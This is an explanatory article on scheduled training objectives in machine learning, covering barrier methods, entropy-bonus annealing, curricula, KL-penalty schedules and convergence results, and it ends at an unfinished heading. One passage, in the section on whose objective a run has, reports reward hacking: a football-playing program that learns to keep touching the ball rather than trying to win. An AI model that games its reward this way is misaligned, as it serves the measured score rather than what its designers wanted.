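# Training with scheduled objectives: annealed bonuses, curricula and fading curiosity rewards

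## What does it mean to change an objective on purpose?

Machine learning systems are trained by adjusting numbers to improve a score. The score can stay the same throughout training, but engineers often change it along the way. They may add a bonus for variety and later withdraw it, start with easy tasks and move on to hard ones, or give a program a reward for reaching unfamiliar places, which shrinks as those places become familiar. A scheduled objective is a loss or reward that changes during training by design, either on a fixed timetable or by a rule that responds to how training is going. The last objective is the loss in force when training stops. The overall aim is what the whole run is for, if it is for anything, and it may differ from the last objective.

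In a simple example from numerical optimisation, the undisputed aim is to find the smallest x that is at least 1. The answer is 1, but a computer that only moves x downhill needs a way to keep x from falling below 1. The barrier method adds a penalty that grows without bound as x falls towards 1, so the computer minimises x − m log(x − 1), where m is a positive weight. The slope of this function is 1 − m/(x − 1), which is zero at x = 1 + m. The minimiser is therefore 2 when m is 1 and 1.1 when m is 0.1, and it approaches 1 as m shrinks towards 0.

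*Convex Optimization*, by Boyd, Vandenberghe and Nobel, gives the general recipe for convex problems. The weight is 1/t, and the minimiser at any stage misses the true optimum by at most the number of constraints divided by t. With one constraint and 1/t = m, this bound is m, exactly the error in the example. The computer solves the problem for one value of t, multiplies t by a factor of typically 10 or 20, and solves again starting from the previous solution. It stops once the bound is small enough. In one of the book's examples, with 100 constraints, the bound falls from 100 to one millionth.

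Even here, the last objective differs from the overall aim. A run that stops at m = 0.1 has a last objective whose minimum is at 1.1, although everyone agrees that the run was meant to find 1. Setting m to exactly 0 would not help, because that removes the penalty that enforces the limit, and x could then fall forever. The aim is clear because somebody wrote down the constrained problem before the run began, and because a theorem relates each stage to that problem. It is also correct to describe the method as a series of different problems. The textbook chapter *Interior Point Methods* presents it as a sequence of subproblems whose solutions trace a path to the constrained optimum. Scheduled training of a neural network seldom has such a theorem behind it, and sometimes nobody has written down the underlying problem.

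### Loss, reward, entropy and divergence

A loss is a number that measures how bad a prediction is. Designers can invent whichever loss suits their task, according to lecture notes from the University of Cambridge. If a network outputs 0.8 where the right answer is 1, its squared-error loss is 0.2 times 0.2, or 0.04. Training means choosing the network's parameters, the adjustable numbers inside it, so that the average loss over the training examples is small.

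Training adjusts the parameters in gradient steps. The gradient is the list of slopes of the loss, one for each parameter. A step moves every parameter against its slope, by a distance proportional to a number called the learning rate. *Landscapes and Gradient Descent*, from the online textbook Dive into Deep Learning, illustrates this with the loss 0.1a² + 2b². At a = −5 and b = −2, the loss is 10.5 and the slopes are −1 and −8. One step with a learning rate of 0.1 leads to a = −4.9 and b = −1.2, where the loss is about 5.3.

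In reinforcement learning, a program acts and receives a reward, a number for which higher is better, but has no right answer to compare its action with. The program's policy is the rule, usually a neural network, that gives the probability of each action in each situation. The return is the sum of the rewards over time, and designers usually discount later ones. With a discount factor of 0.9 per step, a reward of 1 that arrives two steps from now adds 0.81 to the return. The standard objective, in *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) and most other work, is the expected value of this discounted sum.

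A policy's entropy measures how evenly it spreads probability over the actions. It equals minus the sum of p log p, where p is the probability of each action. With natural logarithms, entropy is 0.693 for two equally likely actions, 0.325 for probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and 0 for a policy that always takes the same action. An entropy bonus adds entropy, multiplied by a weight called the temperature, to the reward. Annealing means gradually lowering the temperature.

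The Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, measures how far one set of probabilities, p, lies from another, q. It is the sum of p log(p/q) over all outcomes, and it is 0 only when the two sets are equal. The divergence of the policy with probabilities 0.9 and 0.1 from the even policy is 0.368. This divergence and the policy's entropy of 0.325 add up to 0.693, as they do for any policy over two actions. A penalty on divergence from an even policy is therefore equivalent to a bonus for entropy, as *Regularized Reward-Punishment Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes.

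More often the comparison is with a reference policy, usually an earlier version of the same model. A KL penalty then subtracts the divergence from that policy, times a weight β, from the reward. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives the best policy under this penalty. Its probabilities are the reference probabilities, each multiplied by the exponential of reward divided by β, then rescaled to sum to 1. If the reference policy gives 0.9 to one answer and 0.1 to another, and only the second earns a reward of 1, then with β at 1 the best policy gives the second answer a probability of 0.23. With the same rewards, lowering β to 0.25 raises that probability to 0.86.

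### Why a learning-rate schedule is something else

Nearly every large training run varies its learning rate, but this does not change the objective. In lecture notes from the University of Wisconsin–Madison (2025), the learning rate has a time index, while the function whose gradient it multiplies stays fixed. The rate usually rises from a low value during warmup and then decays. Dive into Deep Learning's *Learning Rate Scheduling* describes warmup in terms of how rapidly the parameters start moving towards the solution, which is separate from where the solution lies.

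Two runs with the same objective can still end in different places if their learning rates differ. Dive into Deep Learning starts two runs at x = 10 on the fixed loss x cos(0.15πx), which has a deep valley near 7.27 and a shallower one near −1.83. With a rate of 0.5, the run settles at 7.269. With a rate of 2, the steps are too large for the run to settle in the sharply curved deep valley, and after 100 steps it is at −1.821.

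A better test is whether the schedule changes how parameter settings rank against each other. In the barrier example with m at 1, the point 2 scores 2 and the point 1.1 scores about 3.4, so 2 is better. With m at 0.1, their scores are 2 and about 1.33, so 1.1 is better. Changing the learning rate never changes the ranking. Multiplying the entire loss by ten doesn't either, and for plain gradient descent it has the same effect as a learning rate ten times larger. Multiplying one term of a two-term loss by ten usually does change the ranking, and most schedules in use work by changing the weight of one term relative to another.

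### What changes, and what drives the change

Some schedules change the weight on a term in the objective, such as m, the temperature or β. Others, called curricula, change the mixture of tasks or examples. In a third kind, the reward depends on the learner's own past, as when a novelty bonus shrinks with each visit to a state.

They differ also in what sets the change in motion. A clock lowers a weight after so many steps, whatever the learner has done. A feedback rule waits for something in the run, such as a success rate above 80 per cent. A person may step in by hand, as OpenAI's engineers did during the training of OpenAI Five, a system that plays the video game Dota 2. Somebody chose every clock and every rule too, of course, but a person counts as the driver only when they intervene while the run is under way. The two ways of sorting are largely independent, as some typical cases show:

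| What changes | Driven by a clock | Driven by a feedback rule | Driven by a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight on a term | Temperature falls steadily to zero over a million steps | β rises whenever the policy drifts too far from its reference | An engineer halves a bonus after looking at the results |
| Mixture of tasks | Long problems replace short ones at a fixed step | Harder mazes appear once the learner solves most of the easy ones | A trainer adds a new kind of task mid-run |
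| Reward that depends on the learner's past | A novelty bonus also shrinks by a set percentage each day | A novelty bonus shrinks as visits accumulate | A human trainer stops praising a trick the learner has mastered |

*A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026), a review, distinguishes five things that can drive a change in objective: a predetermined schedule, the learner's accumulated experience, its measured performance, its stage in an outside structure such as a curriculum, and feedback from a human trainer. These categories are Bahrpeyma's own, not standard terms. A predetermined schedule is fully known before training starts, but with the other four, two runs of the same code can go through different sequences of objectives, because the sequence depends partly on what the learner does.

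Bahrpeyma also distinguishes between revising the rule that computes a reward and leaving the rule alone while its input changes. This distinction is important for rewards that depend on the past. Suppose a program earns a bonus of one divided by the square root of the number of times it has entered a room. The first visit earns 1, the fourth earns 0.5, and the hundredth earns 0.1. The bonus changes with each visit if we treat it as a function of the room alone, but it is a fixed function of the room and the visit count together. A reward is stationary if it is the same function of state and action throughout training. The augmented state is the ordinary state plus whatever else the reward depends on, which here is the count. Whether a reward is stationary can therefore depend on what the state includes.

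### Two senses of "final"

The "final objective" of a training run can mean the one that comes last or the one wanted for its own sake, as when philosophers contrast a final end with the means to it. If the objective never changes, the difference is hardly noticeable. A schedule can end on an objective that is only a means, or drop one that is wanted for its own sake before the run is over.

In the barrier method, the last objective still includes a tiny penalty that nobody wants for its own sake. Similarly, the last stage of training a language model might reward short replies even though the developers care mainly about correct ones and treat brevity as a finishing touch. An objective that someone wants for its own sake may also apply from the first step. In the standard form of reward shaping, as Bahrpeyma describes it, the learner trains on a task reward plus an extra guiding reward,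 but its designers judge it on the task reward alone. If the guiding reward stays on until training stops, the last objective is the sum of the two, while the criterion is still the task reward. It is clearest to use "last" only for order in time, not for what the designers ultimately want.

### Whose objective?

There is a further ambiguity in asking what a run is aiming at, since at least three different things might have the aim.

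Designers are the easiest case because they are people. They can have purposes in the ordinary sense, and we can ask them about those purposes. A designer may want a robot that walks and see every reward in the schedule as a tool for getting one. Designers can also disagree with each other or change their minds halfway through.

The training process consists of the gradient steps and whatever changes the loss between them. If it has a goal at all, it has one only in a weak sense, for instance that its steps tend to lead to a certain outcome from many starting points. Each step tends to lower the loss in use at that moment, but whether the steps together tend towards any outcome depends on the schedule.

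When training stops, the loss is no longer computed and only the trained policy remains, a fixed rule that turns situations into probabilities of actions. If the policy has goals, the evidence for them has to come from its behavior and the network's internals. The last loss function used in training is not the same thing as those goals, though it is a clue to them.

What designers want, what training increases and what the resulting policy does can all differ. Murphy's survey *Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives the example of a football-playing program that receives an extra reward for touching the ball. The designers want it to win, but training increases a total reward that includes the touches, so the program may learn to touch the ball over and over instead of trying to win. The survey calls the wider problem reward hacking, where a program maximises the reward it receives without doing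 what the user wanted.

### Three candidate answers

On one view, a run with a changing loss has a single final objective, and the earlier losses are means to it, much as the large values of m are means to finding the constrained minimum. Those who hold this view still have to say which objective it is. It might be the last loss, the criterion by which the designers judge the result, or some fixed function that takes training time as part of an augmented state and determines each stage's loss.

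On another view, the run has a sequence of objectives, and no single one describes the whole run. This fits how Adamczyk, Rojas and Kulkarni (2026) describe scheduled training in *Thermodynamics of Reinforcement Learning Curricula*. They treat curricula, falling temperatures and reward shaping as sequences of related tasks, and a schedule as a path through the space of possible reward settings. In the physical theory they borrow, the work required for a change depends only on its two endpoints if the change is slow enough for the system to settle at each point. For a learner, changing the objective that slowly would mean letting the policy converge fully at every stage. Faster changes require extra work that depends on the path.

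The remaining view is that the run has no objective of its own. Each gradient step is computed from the current loss, and the schedule may change that loss between steps, but no part of the procedure needs to have an aim that persists through the changes. The people who set up the run have purposes, and the resulting policy may or may not have some. On this view, "the goal of the run" loosely refers to one or the other.

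Which view seems right may depend on whose objective is meant. Someone could consistently say that the designers had one final objective, that the training process went through a sequence of them, and that the policy has none. It will also depend on how strictly one defines "goal". Murphy similarly argues that whether the reward hypothesis is true, that is, whether all goals and purposes amount to maximising the expected sum of a reward, depends on what one means by "goals and purposes".

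## Where does a run end up when its entropy bonus is annealed?

Annealing an entropy bonus takes its name from simulated annealing, which Scott Kirkpatrick, Daniel Gelatt and Mario Vecchi introduced in 1983 for problems with too many possible arrangements to check one by one, such as placing the components of a computer chip. Each arrangement has an energy, and lower is better. The computer proposes a small random change and accepts it if the energy would fall. If the energy would rise, it accepts the change with probability exp(−rise/temperature). For a rise of 0.1, this probability is 0.90 at a temperature of 1, 0.37 at 0.1, and less than 1 in 20,000 at 0.01. The temperature starts high and falls slowly, so the search can pass through worse arrangements early on to escape a poor one, but later it rarely accepts a change that raises the energy.

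Each arrangement has a fixed energy. If the temperature also stays fixed for long enough, the search visits each arrangement with probability proportional to exp(−energy/temperature). These probabilities minimise the free energy, which is the average energy minus the temperature times the entropy.

Suppose a search chooses among three arrangements with energies 0, 0.1 and 1. If it always chooses the lowest-energy one, its free energy is 0 at any temperature. If it spends a third of its time in each, its average energy is 0.37 and its entropy is 1.10, so its free energy is −0.73 at a temperature of 1 and 0.36 at 0.01. The even spread is therefore better at the high temperature and worse at the low one. Cooling changes how sets of probabilities rank by free energy without changing how the arrangements rank by energy.

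In reinforcement learning, training adjusts the probabilities, so lowering the temperature changes the objective. If the reward is 1 minus the energy, the expected reward plus the entropy bonus equals 1 minus the free energy, so maximising this sum is the same as minimising the free energy.

### The best policy at each temperature

In the simplest case, the program picks one action in a single state, collects its reward and stops. The best policy, known as the softmax, then gives each action a probability proportional to exp(reward/temperature). To see why, let Z be the sum of exp(reward/temperature) over all actions. For any policy, the objective equals the temperature times the difference between log Z and the KL divergence of that policy from the softmax. Only the divergence depends on the policy, and it reaches its minimum of zero only when the policy is the softmax.

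The best policies for rewards of 1, 0.9 and 0 are as follows. The shortfall is how far a policy's expected reward is below 1, the maximum possible.

| Temperature | Best probabilities | Expected reward | Shortfall | Temperature × log 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.44, 0.40, 0.16 | 0.798 | 0.202 | 1.10 |
| 0.1 | 0.73, 0.27, 0.00 | 0.973 | 0.027 | 0.11 |
| 0.01 | 0.99995, 0.00005, 0.00 | 0.999995 | 0.000005 | 0.011 |

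The last column is a standard upper bound on the shortfall. The entropy of a policy over three actions cannot exceed log 3, so the bonus can never make up for losing more reward than the temperature times log 3. The bound is very loose at low temperatures. Müller and Cayci (2024), in *Optimal Rates of Convergence for Entropy Regularization in Discounted Markov Decision Processes*, proved that the shortfall shrinks exponentially in 1/temperature when there are finitely many states and actions. Their lower bound matches their upper bound except for a polynomial factor. In the example, the shortfall at low temperatures is close to 0.1 × exp(−0.1/temperature), where 0.1 is the gap between the best and second-best rewards. The effect of a given temperature depends on how it compares with that gap. At a temperature of 0.1 the two are equal, and the policy still takes the second-best action 27 per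 cent of the time.

With many states, the entropy term still makes the best policy unique, according to the survey *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2025). But unless the temperature is unreasonably large, the term generally does not make the objective concave, meaning free of the dips and bends that can keep a hill-climbing method from reaching the highest point. So even if we know the best policy at each temperature, we still have to show that training reaches it.

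### Reaching the target at a fixed temperature

Mei, Xiao and colleagues (2020) worked this out for an idealised learner in *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods*. The learner stores a separate adjustable number, called a logit, for each action in each state, and applies the softmax to the logits to get its action probabilities. It uses the exact gradient rather than an estimate from experience.

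Without an entropy bonus, each step changes an action's logit by the learning rate, times the action's current probability, times the amount by which its reward exceeds the policy's average. The logit of a good action therefore rises slowly when the policy seldom chooses it. Mei and colleagues show this with three actions whose rewards are 1, 0.9 and 0.1. From starting probabilities of 0.05, 0.01 and 0.94, the policy is close to the optimum after 100 steps. If the first two probabilities are swapped, it needs more than 7,000 steps to move away from the second-best action. With this start, the second-best action's logit initially rises about 4.4 times as fast as the best action's, even though its reward is lower.

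The learner converges to the optimal policy. Its error after t steps is at most a constant divided by t, and Mei and colleagues proved that no general guarantee can improve on this rate. The constant depends on the lowest probability the learner gives the best action during training.

With a fixed positive temperature, the target is the softmax policy, where the logits times the temperature equal the rewards, apart from a constant added to all of them. Each step multiplies the remaining mismatch between the scaled logits and the rewards by at most 1 − (temperature × learning rate × smallest action probability). The softmax policy gives every action some probability, so the smallest probability never approaches zero, and the mismatch shrinks exponentially. A similar result holds with many states if training starts in every state with some positive probability. The learner converges much faster,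 but to a policy biased away from the highest reward.

Exponential convergence can still be slow. In the three-action example, with the largest learning rate the theorem allows, the smallest probability near the target is 0.16 at a temperature of 1, and the theorem's bound on the mismatch halves in about four steps. At a temperature of 0.1, the smallest probability is 0.00003 and the bound takes about 21,000 steps to halve. Training may be faster than the bound guarantees, but the calculation gives a reason to start at a high temperature even if the aim is a low-temperature policy.

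Mei and colleagues found that an entropy bonus helps even a learner that has the exact gradient and so has nothing to explore. Most accounts of entropy bonuses stress exploration, since a spread-out policy tries more actions. Mei and colleagues doubt that entropy is a satisfactory answer to exploration. An entropy bonus spreads probability over actions regardless of which ones the learner is still uncertain about.

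### Removing the bias

One remedy is to train with the bonus for a while and then switch it off. At any temperature, the softmax policy gives the best action the highest probability. Once the best action is the most probable, plain policy gradient can only increase its probability, so the run cannot go through a slow escape from a second-best action. Mei and colleagues proved that, from any starting point, the error after the switch is at most a constant divided by the number of further steps. With three actions, the constant is at most 45.

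The first stage must be long enough, though, and the required length grows like exp(1/temperature), a factor of about 3 at a temperature of 1 and about 22,000 at 0.1. It also depends on the gap between the two best rewards, which the learner does not know. Mei and colleagues suggest switching when the policy has almost stopped changing. Such a run ends by optimizing expected reward alone, and the entropy bonus only brings the policy to a good starting point for that stage.

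A gradual decrease is harder to analyse, because the target moves while the learner approaches it. Mei and colleagues lower the temperature in proportion to 1/log t. Their bound on the error has one term for the bias of the current target, which vanishes as the temperature falls, and another for how far the policy lags behind that target. The lag term shrinks only if the sum of the smallest action probability at each step keeps growing. When cooling succeeds, that probability goes to zero, so the sum may level off and the guarantee may fail.

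If the policy keeps up with its target in the example with rewards of 1, 0.9 and 0, the temperature must fall no faster than 1/log t for the total to grow without limit. The bias term in the bound is then 3 divided by the tenth root of t, which is still 0.3 after ten billion steps. The target's true bias at that point is only about 0.009, so the proof technique accounts for part of the problem. Mei and colleagues conjecture that in some cases cooling beats training without a bonus, and their simulations support this, but they left the case of many states open. Their cooling rule lowers the temperature and also scales up all the logits at each step to match the colder target.

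### Cooling schedules with a proven rate

Sethi, Šiška and Zhang (2024) obtained full guarantees for a different update, mirror descent, in *Entropy Annealing for Policy Mirror Descent in Continuous Time and Space*. Mirror descent multiplies each action's probability by an exponential of how good the action currently looks, then rescales the probabilities to sum to 1. A rare action's logit can therefore rise as fast as a common one's. In the paper's setting, the policy steers a randomly moving system until the system leaves a given region, and the aim is to keep the total cost low.

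Sethi and colleagues bound the error by the sum of an optimisation error, which is the distance from the best policy at the current temperature, and the bias of that best policy. Faster cooling reduces the bias but leaves less time to reduce the optimisation error. In the table, s is the training time so far and S is a total training time fixed in advance. The bounds omit constants and, for infinitely many actions, some logarithmic factors.

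| Available actions | Temperature | Bound on the error |
|---|---|---|
| Finitely many | Constant at 1/S | 1/S |
| Finitely many | Falling as 1/(1 + s) | 1/s |
| Infinitely many | Constant at log(S + 1)/S | 1/S |
| Infinitely many | Falling as 1/√(1 + s) | 1/√s |
| Infinitely many | Falling as log(1 + s)/(1 + s) | 1/log s |

When there are infinitely many actions, such as the possible angles of a steering wheel, these rates hold only under an extra assumption about how quickly the problem with the bonus approaches the problem without it. In the last row, cooling faster makes the guarantee worse.

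Annealing never beats a well-chosen constant temperature in this table, and its guarantee is weaker with infinitely many actions. Its advantage is that it does not require choosing the length of the run beforehand. An annealed run keeps improving, whereas a constant temperature leaves a bias that further training cannot remove. Sethi and colleagues do not know whether a better cooling schedule exists for infinitely many actions. When they computed their bound for a family of schedules, the best one depended on how long the run lasted.

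They also proved that, in this idealised setting, if the temperature only falls, the cost including the entropy term never rises during training, even though it is always computed at the current temperature.

Whether entropy speeds up training depends on the update. With finitely many states and actions, Müller and Cayci show that mirror descent on the reward alone, equivalent here to natural policy gradient, has an error that shrinks exponentially in the number of steps. With an entropy bonus, their guarantee is exponential only in the square root of that number, because the temperature has to balance two errors. For a run of k steps, the optimisation error behaves like exp(−temperature × k) and the bias like exp(−1/temperature), leaving out constants. A temperature of 1/√k makes both equal to exp(−√k). So the bonus speeds up the slow escapes of plain policy gradient, but mirror descent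 with exact gradients and finitely many actions converges quickly without it.

### Which assumptions do deep networks break?

Practical training violates most of the conditions behind these theorems. A neural network shares parameters across states instead of having a separate logit for each action in each state, so a step that makes an action more likely in one state also changes the policy in others. *Global linear convergence of entropy-regularized softmax policy gradient beyond tabular MDPs* (2026) works on extending the exponential rate beyond the tabular case, but for a fixed temperature rather than a falling one.

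Real learners also estimate their gradients from samples. *Beyond Softmax and Entropy* (2026) bounds the number of samples that softmax policy gradient needs in this case. The bound grows exponentially in 1/(1 − discount factor), which is 10 for a discount factor of 0.9 and 100 for 0.99, so the guarantee is of little practical use for tasks with long horizons. The paper proposes replacing the softmax and the entropy term with a matched pair of other functions, for which its bounds are better.

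Training runs also violate the requirement that every state have a positive probability of being the starting state. A program that learns a video game usually starts at the beginning and may never reach the later levels. Mei and colleagues construct a problem where the starting distribution leaves out one state. The gradient for that state is zero, and training can settle permanently on a policy that acts badly there. Lowering the temperature slowly does not help with a state the learner never visits.

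Annealing may still work in deep networks, but the theorems do not establish where a deep network will end up, so any lasting effect of the earlier temperatures has to be measured.

### A vanished bonus can still choose the answer

So far there has been only one best action, so every successful method ends at the same policy. If the rewards are instead 1, 1 and 0, any policy that never takes the third action is optimal, however it divides its choices between the other two. These policies all have the same expected reward, so which one a run reaches depends on the path training took.

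The softmax policy gives the two good actions the same probability at every temperature. That probability is 0.42 at a temperature of 1 and approaches 0.5 as the temperature falls to zero. A run that cools slowly enough to stay close to this policy therefore ends near an even split, wherever it starts.

Plain policy gradient behaves differently. Suppose three actions start with probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the first two have the same, higher reward. Each logit changes in proportion to its action's current probability, so the first action gains more than the second. With very small steps, one can calculate the path exactly. When the third action's probability has fallen to 0.01, the first two are at 0.78 and 0.21, and when it reaches 0.001, they are at 0.90 and 0.10. In the limit, the first action's probability approaches 1. The analysis by Mei and colleagues is consistent with this,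 since it bounds only the sum of the tied actions' probabilities.

Other methods preserve the initial ratio of 5 to 3. Mirror descent does so because it multiplies the probabilities of equally rewarded actions by the same factor. A slowly vanishing KL penalty does so when the starting policy is also the reference policy. From the same start, the endpoints are:

| Training method | Limiting probabilities |
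|---|---|
| Entropy bonus, annealed slowly to zero | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| KL penalty towards the starting policy, annealed slowly to zero | 0.625, 0.375, 0 |
| Mirror descent on the reward alone | 0.625, 0.375, 0 |
| Plain policy gradient on the reward alone | 1, 0, 0 |

All four policies earn the maximum expected reward of 1. In each of the two annealed runs, the extra term determines which optimal policy the run reaches, even though its weight is zero by the end. An even split tends not to last if training continues by plain policy gradient after the bonus is gone, because sampling noise is bound to create a small difference between the two probabilities, and that difference tends to grow.

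The two middle rows agree along the whole path as well as at its end. Müller and Cayci proved that mirror descent on the reward alone, run in continuous time from the reference policy, reaches at each time t the policy that is optimal for a KL penalty of weight 1/t. In the one-state case, both policies are the reference probabilities times exp(t × reward), rescaled to sum to 1. This path is closely related to the path of solutions in the barrier method. The same sequence of policies can therefore come from solving a changing objective exactly at each stage or from approaching a fixed objective gradually, and nobody could tell which from the policies alone.

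### Ties that involve the future

When actions affect which states come next, the policy doesn't generally end up with an even split. In *Convergence Theorems for Entropy-Regularized and Distributional Reinforcement Learning*, Jhaveri, Wiltzer and colleagues (2025) show that, with finitely many states and actions, the best policy approaches one particular optimal policy as the temperature goes to zero. This is the optimal policy with the smallest divergence from the reference policy, averaged over the states it visits. Because of the averaging, it may give up variety in one state to gain more later.

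Suppose two actions lead to the same total reward. One opens a wide route, where two actions are tied for best at every later step, and the other opens a narrow route, where each step has only one best action. With a discount factor of 0.9, the wide route collects extra entropy worth 0.9 × 0.693/0.1, or about 6.24, times the temperature. The softmax divides values by the temperature to turn them into probabilities, so the temperature cancels. As the temperature goes to zero, the odds in favour of the wide route therefore approach exp(6.24), or about 512 to 1, even though the bonus itself becomes negligible.

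Jhaveri and colleagues found the same kind of effect in a test problem with three states and two actions. In one state both actions were optimal, yet ordinary annealing ended with almost all the probability on one of them.

To prevent this, they use two temperatures. The learner estimates action values with a low temperature, then turns them into probabilities with a higher one. Both fall to zero, but the lower one must fall faster, for instance as the square of the higher one. Expected future entropy then has less and less effect on the learner's present choice. The odds between the wide and narrow routes drop to about 1.9 to 1 when the higher temperature is 0.1, and to about 1.06 to 1 when it is 0.01.

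In the limit, this method gives the reference policy restricted to the optimal actions. If the reference policy is uniform, every optimal action in a state gets the same probability. The intermediate policies are deliberately suboptimal for the entropy-regularised objective at either temperature, in exchange for control over where the run ends. Jhaveri and colleagues did not establish how quickly the policies converge, so practitioners cannot use their result to decide how low the temperatures have to go.

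The choice among equally rewarded policies can matter in practice. In another of their examples, with a discount factor of 0.5, one action has a guaranteed return of 2, and another returns 4 or 0 with equal probability. The expected returns are the same, but someone who cares about safety may well prefer the guaranteed one. Since the reward doesn't favor either action, the details of the annealing determine which one the final policy prefers.

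Cooling can also fail to reach the true optimum, however slow it is. Suppose the actions are the numbers from 0 to 1, and the reward is 1 for picking exactly 0.5 and 0 otherwise. A uniform reference policy picks exactly 0.5 with probability zero, and so does every policy with a finite divergence from it. The best expected reward is therefore 0 at every positive temperature and in the limit, although a policy that always picks 0.5 would earn 1. This cannot happen with finitely many actions if the reference policy gives each of them some probability. With continuous actions, ruling it out requires some smoothness in the rewards and in how the system moves.

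### What does the choice of schedule cost?

If a run stays close to the best policy at every temperature, schedules with the same endpoints lead to nearly the same policy, but they can differ in how much adaptation they require. Adamczyk and colleagues measure this with "excess work", the extra work that faster changes require. At each moment, it depends on how fast the designers are changing the reward settings and how differently the current policy and a fully adapted one would respond to the change.

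For fairly slow schedules, the excess work is approximately the sum over time of the friction times the square of the schedule's speed. Friction measures how strongly, and for how long, the quantities that the schedule reweights fluctuate under the current policy. When several settings change at once, friction becomes a table called the friction tensor, with an entry for each pair of settings.

When only one setting changes, the schedule with the least excess work moves at a speed proportional to 1 divided by the square root of the friction. For example, if a setting has to move from 0 to 1 in one unit of time, and the friction is 1 in the first half of the range and 9 in the second, the excess work at constant speed is 5. Moving three times as fast through the first half as through the second reduces it to 4. A schedule that changes its settings linearly over time minimizes excess work only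 if the friction is the same everywhere. That is unlikely, because the friction depends on the policy, which changes during the run.

When a schedule changes two settings, the path that loses the least reward may also need to bend. Adamczyk and colleagues computed the friction for a 7-by-7 grid with a reward in each of two opposite corners. When the two rewards are equal and positive, the corners attract the program equally and the friction rises sharply. In their calculation, the best path from one pair of reward values to another curved around this region and lost less reward along the way than a straight line.

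For an entropy bonus, the friction depends on how much the rewards vary and how long their fluctuations last. The resulting method, MEW (for "minimum excess work"), lowers the temperature slowly while the rewards fluctuate strongly and faster once they settle. The exact rule is not entirely clear, because the formula in the text makes the cooling rate proportional to the square of the temperature, while the published pseudocode makes it proportional to the cube.

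Adamczyk and colleagues tested MEW on Humanoid-v5, a standard task that involves controlling a simulated human body. They compared it with two constant temperatures and with the usual automatic method, which adjusts the temperature by feedback to keep the entropy near a target. MEW scored higher than the automatic method and varied less between runs. The automatic method first cut the temperature so quickly that the policy became nearly deterministic, and then had to raise it again, while MEW only lowered it. MEW's performance was similar across speed settings from one ten-millionth to one ten-thousandth.

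This is a small test, with one environment and five runs per method. The friction estimates came from the 5,000 most recent steps in the program's memory, which only approximate the current policy's behavior. The theory also assumes that the policy has almost adapted to each temperature before the next change, but a deep network may be far from adapted in the middle of training. The higher score makes MEW a promising schedule, but it does not show that lower excess work caused the improvement. Adamczyk and colleagues leave open whether deliberately raising the temperature again sometimes helps.

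## Is a self-adjusting KL or entropy coefficient a change of objective?

A feedback rule can also adjust the weight on an entropy bonus or a KL penalty to keep the policy's entropy, or its divergence from the reference policy, near a target level. The loss then changes at almost every step, even if the target never does. Whether the run's objective has changed depends on whether we define the objective by the loss or by the target.

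KL penalties are most familiar from the fine-tuning of language models. The model writes responses to prompts, each response earns a reward, and training makes the well-rewarded responses more likely. The reward may come from a second network trained to predict human preferences, or from a program that checks the answer. For a prompt x and a response y, the penalised reward is

r(x, y) − β log(π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)),

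where r is the reward, π is the policy's probability of writing y, and π_ref is the reference policy's. The average of the log term over the policy's own responses is the KL divergence. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) finds the best policy by setting the slope of the averaged objective to zero. At that point the log ratio equals r(x, y)/β plus a constant for each prompt, which is the earlier rule of reweighting the reference policy by exp(reward/β). A language model has far too many possible responses for anyone to compute this policy exactly, so training can only approach it.

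With a fixed β, the target policy doesn't change, but it can have very little variety even when the KL penalty is positive. *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026) shows how small β must be for one strategy to take over. Suppose the best strategy earns 1 more than any other and the reference policy uses it 10 per cent of the time. The target policy uses it at least 99 per cent of the time once β is below about 0.147. If the reference policy uses it once in a million times, the threshold falls only to about 0.054.

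Developers may also want the penalty for different reasons. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) gives three. The penalty acts as an entropy bonus, and it keeps the policy close to the kind of text on which the reward network's scores are valid. In the paper's experiments on writing style, it was also part of the task, because people judged only the style and the researchers relied on the penalty to keep the text coherent and on topic. Lowering β to zero in those experiments would have removed something the designers wanted. Where the penalty is only a safeguard, developers may lose nothing by removing it near the end of training.

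### Lowering the penalty on a clock

Kakkar, Dhir and colleagues (2026), in *RETOOLSQL*, lowered the KL coefficient β on a fixed schedule while training models to translate questions into SQL, the standard language for database queries. The model can run trial queries and inspect the results before it gives its final answer. The largest of several reward terms is for a query that returns the right data. The reference policy is the model as it was when reinforcement learning began. β is 0.005 for the first 40 steps, 0.001 for the next 40, and 0 from then on.

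They compared this schedule with training without a KL penalty, using a small model, Gemma 4 E4B. Entropy fell from 0.40 to 0.20 under the schedule. Without the penalty, it fell to 0.10, collapsing in the first 40 steps, and accuracy stalled. The scheduled run kept improving past step 100. Its final accuracy was 2.09 percentage points higher when the model always chose the most probable next word, and 1.96 points higher with a majority vote over 16 attempts.

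Both runs ended on the same objective, which had no KL penalty, so the gain came from the first 80 steps. It is less clear whether lowering β helped, because Kakkar and colleagues did not report a run with β held at 0.005 or 0.001 throughout, and such a run might have done as well or better. The comparison also covers only one task and one small model. Their main model, with 31 billion parameters, started with an entropy of only 0.17, so there was less entropy for the penalty to preserve.

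### A controller with a target

With a fixed β, developers choose how heavily to penalise divergence, but the amount of divergence that results depends on the run. Ziegler and colleagues found that runs with the same β but different random seeds could end with quite different divergences, which made them hard to compare. In some experiments they therefore set a target divergence and used a controller to adjust β.

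The controller measures the current divergence, subtracts the target, and divides by the target to get a relative error. It limits this error to between −0.2 and 0.2, then multiplies β by 1 plus a tenth of the error. In one experiment, the target was 8. If the divergence is 10, the relative error is 0.25, which the controller cuts to 0.2, so β rises by 2 per cent. If the divergence is 7, the error is −0.125 and β falls by 1.25 per cent. Because no update can raise β by more than 2 per cent, doubling it takes at least about 35 updates. The limit slows the controller but does not change where it settles, since β stops changing only when the divergence equals the target.

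### The temperature as a Lagrange multiplier

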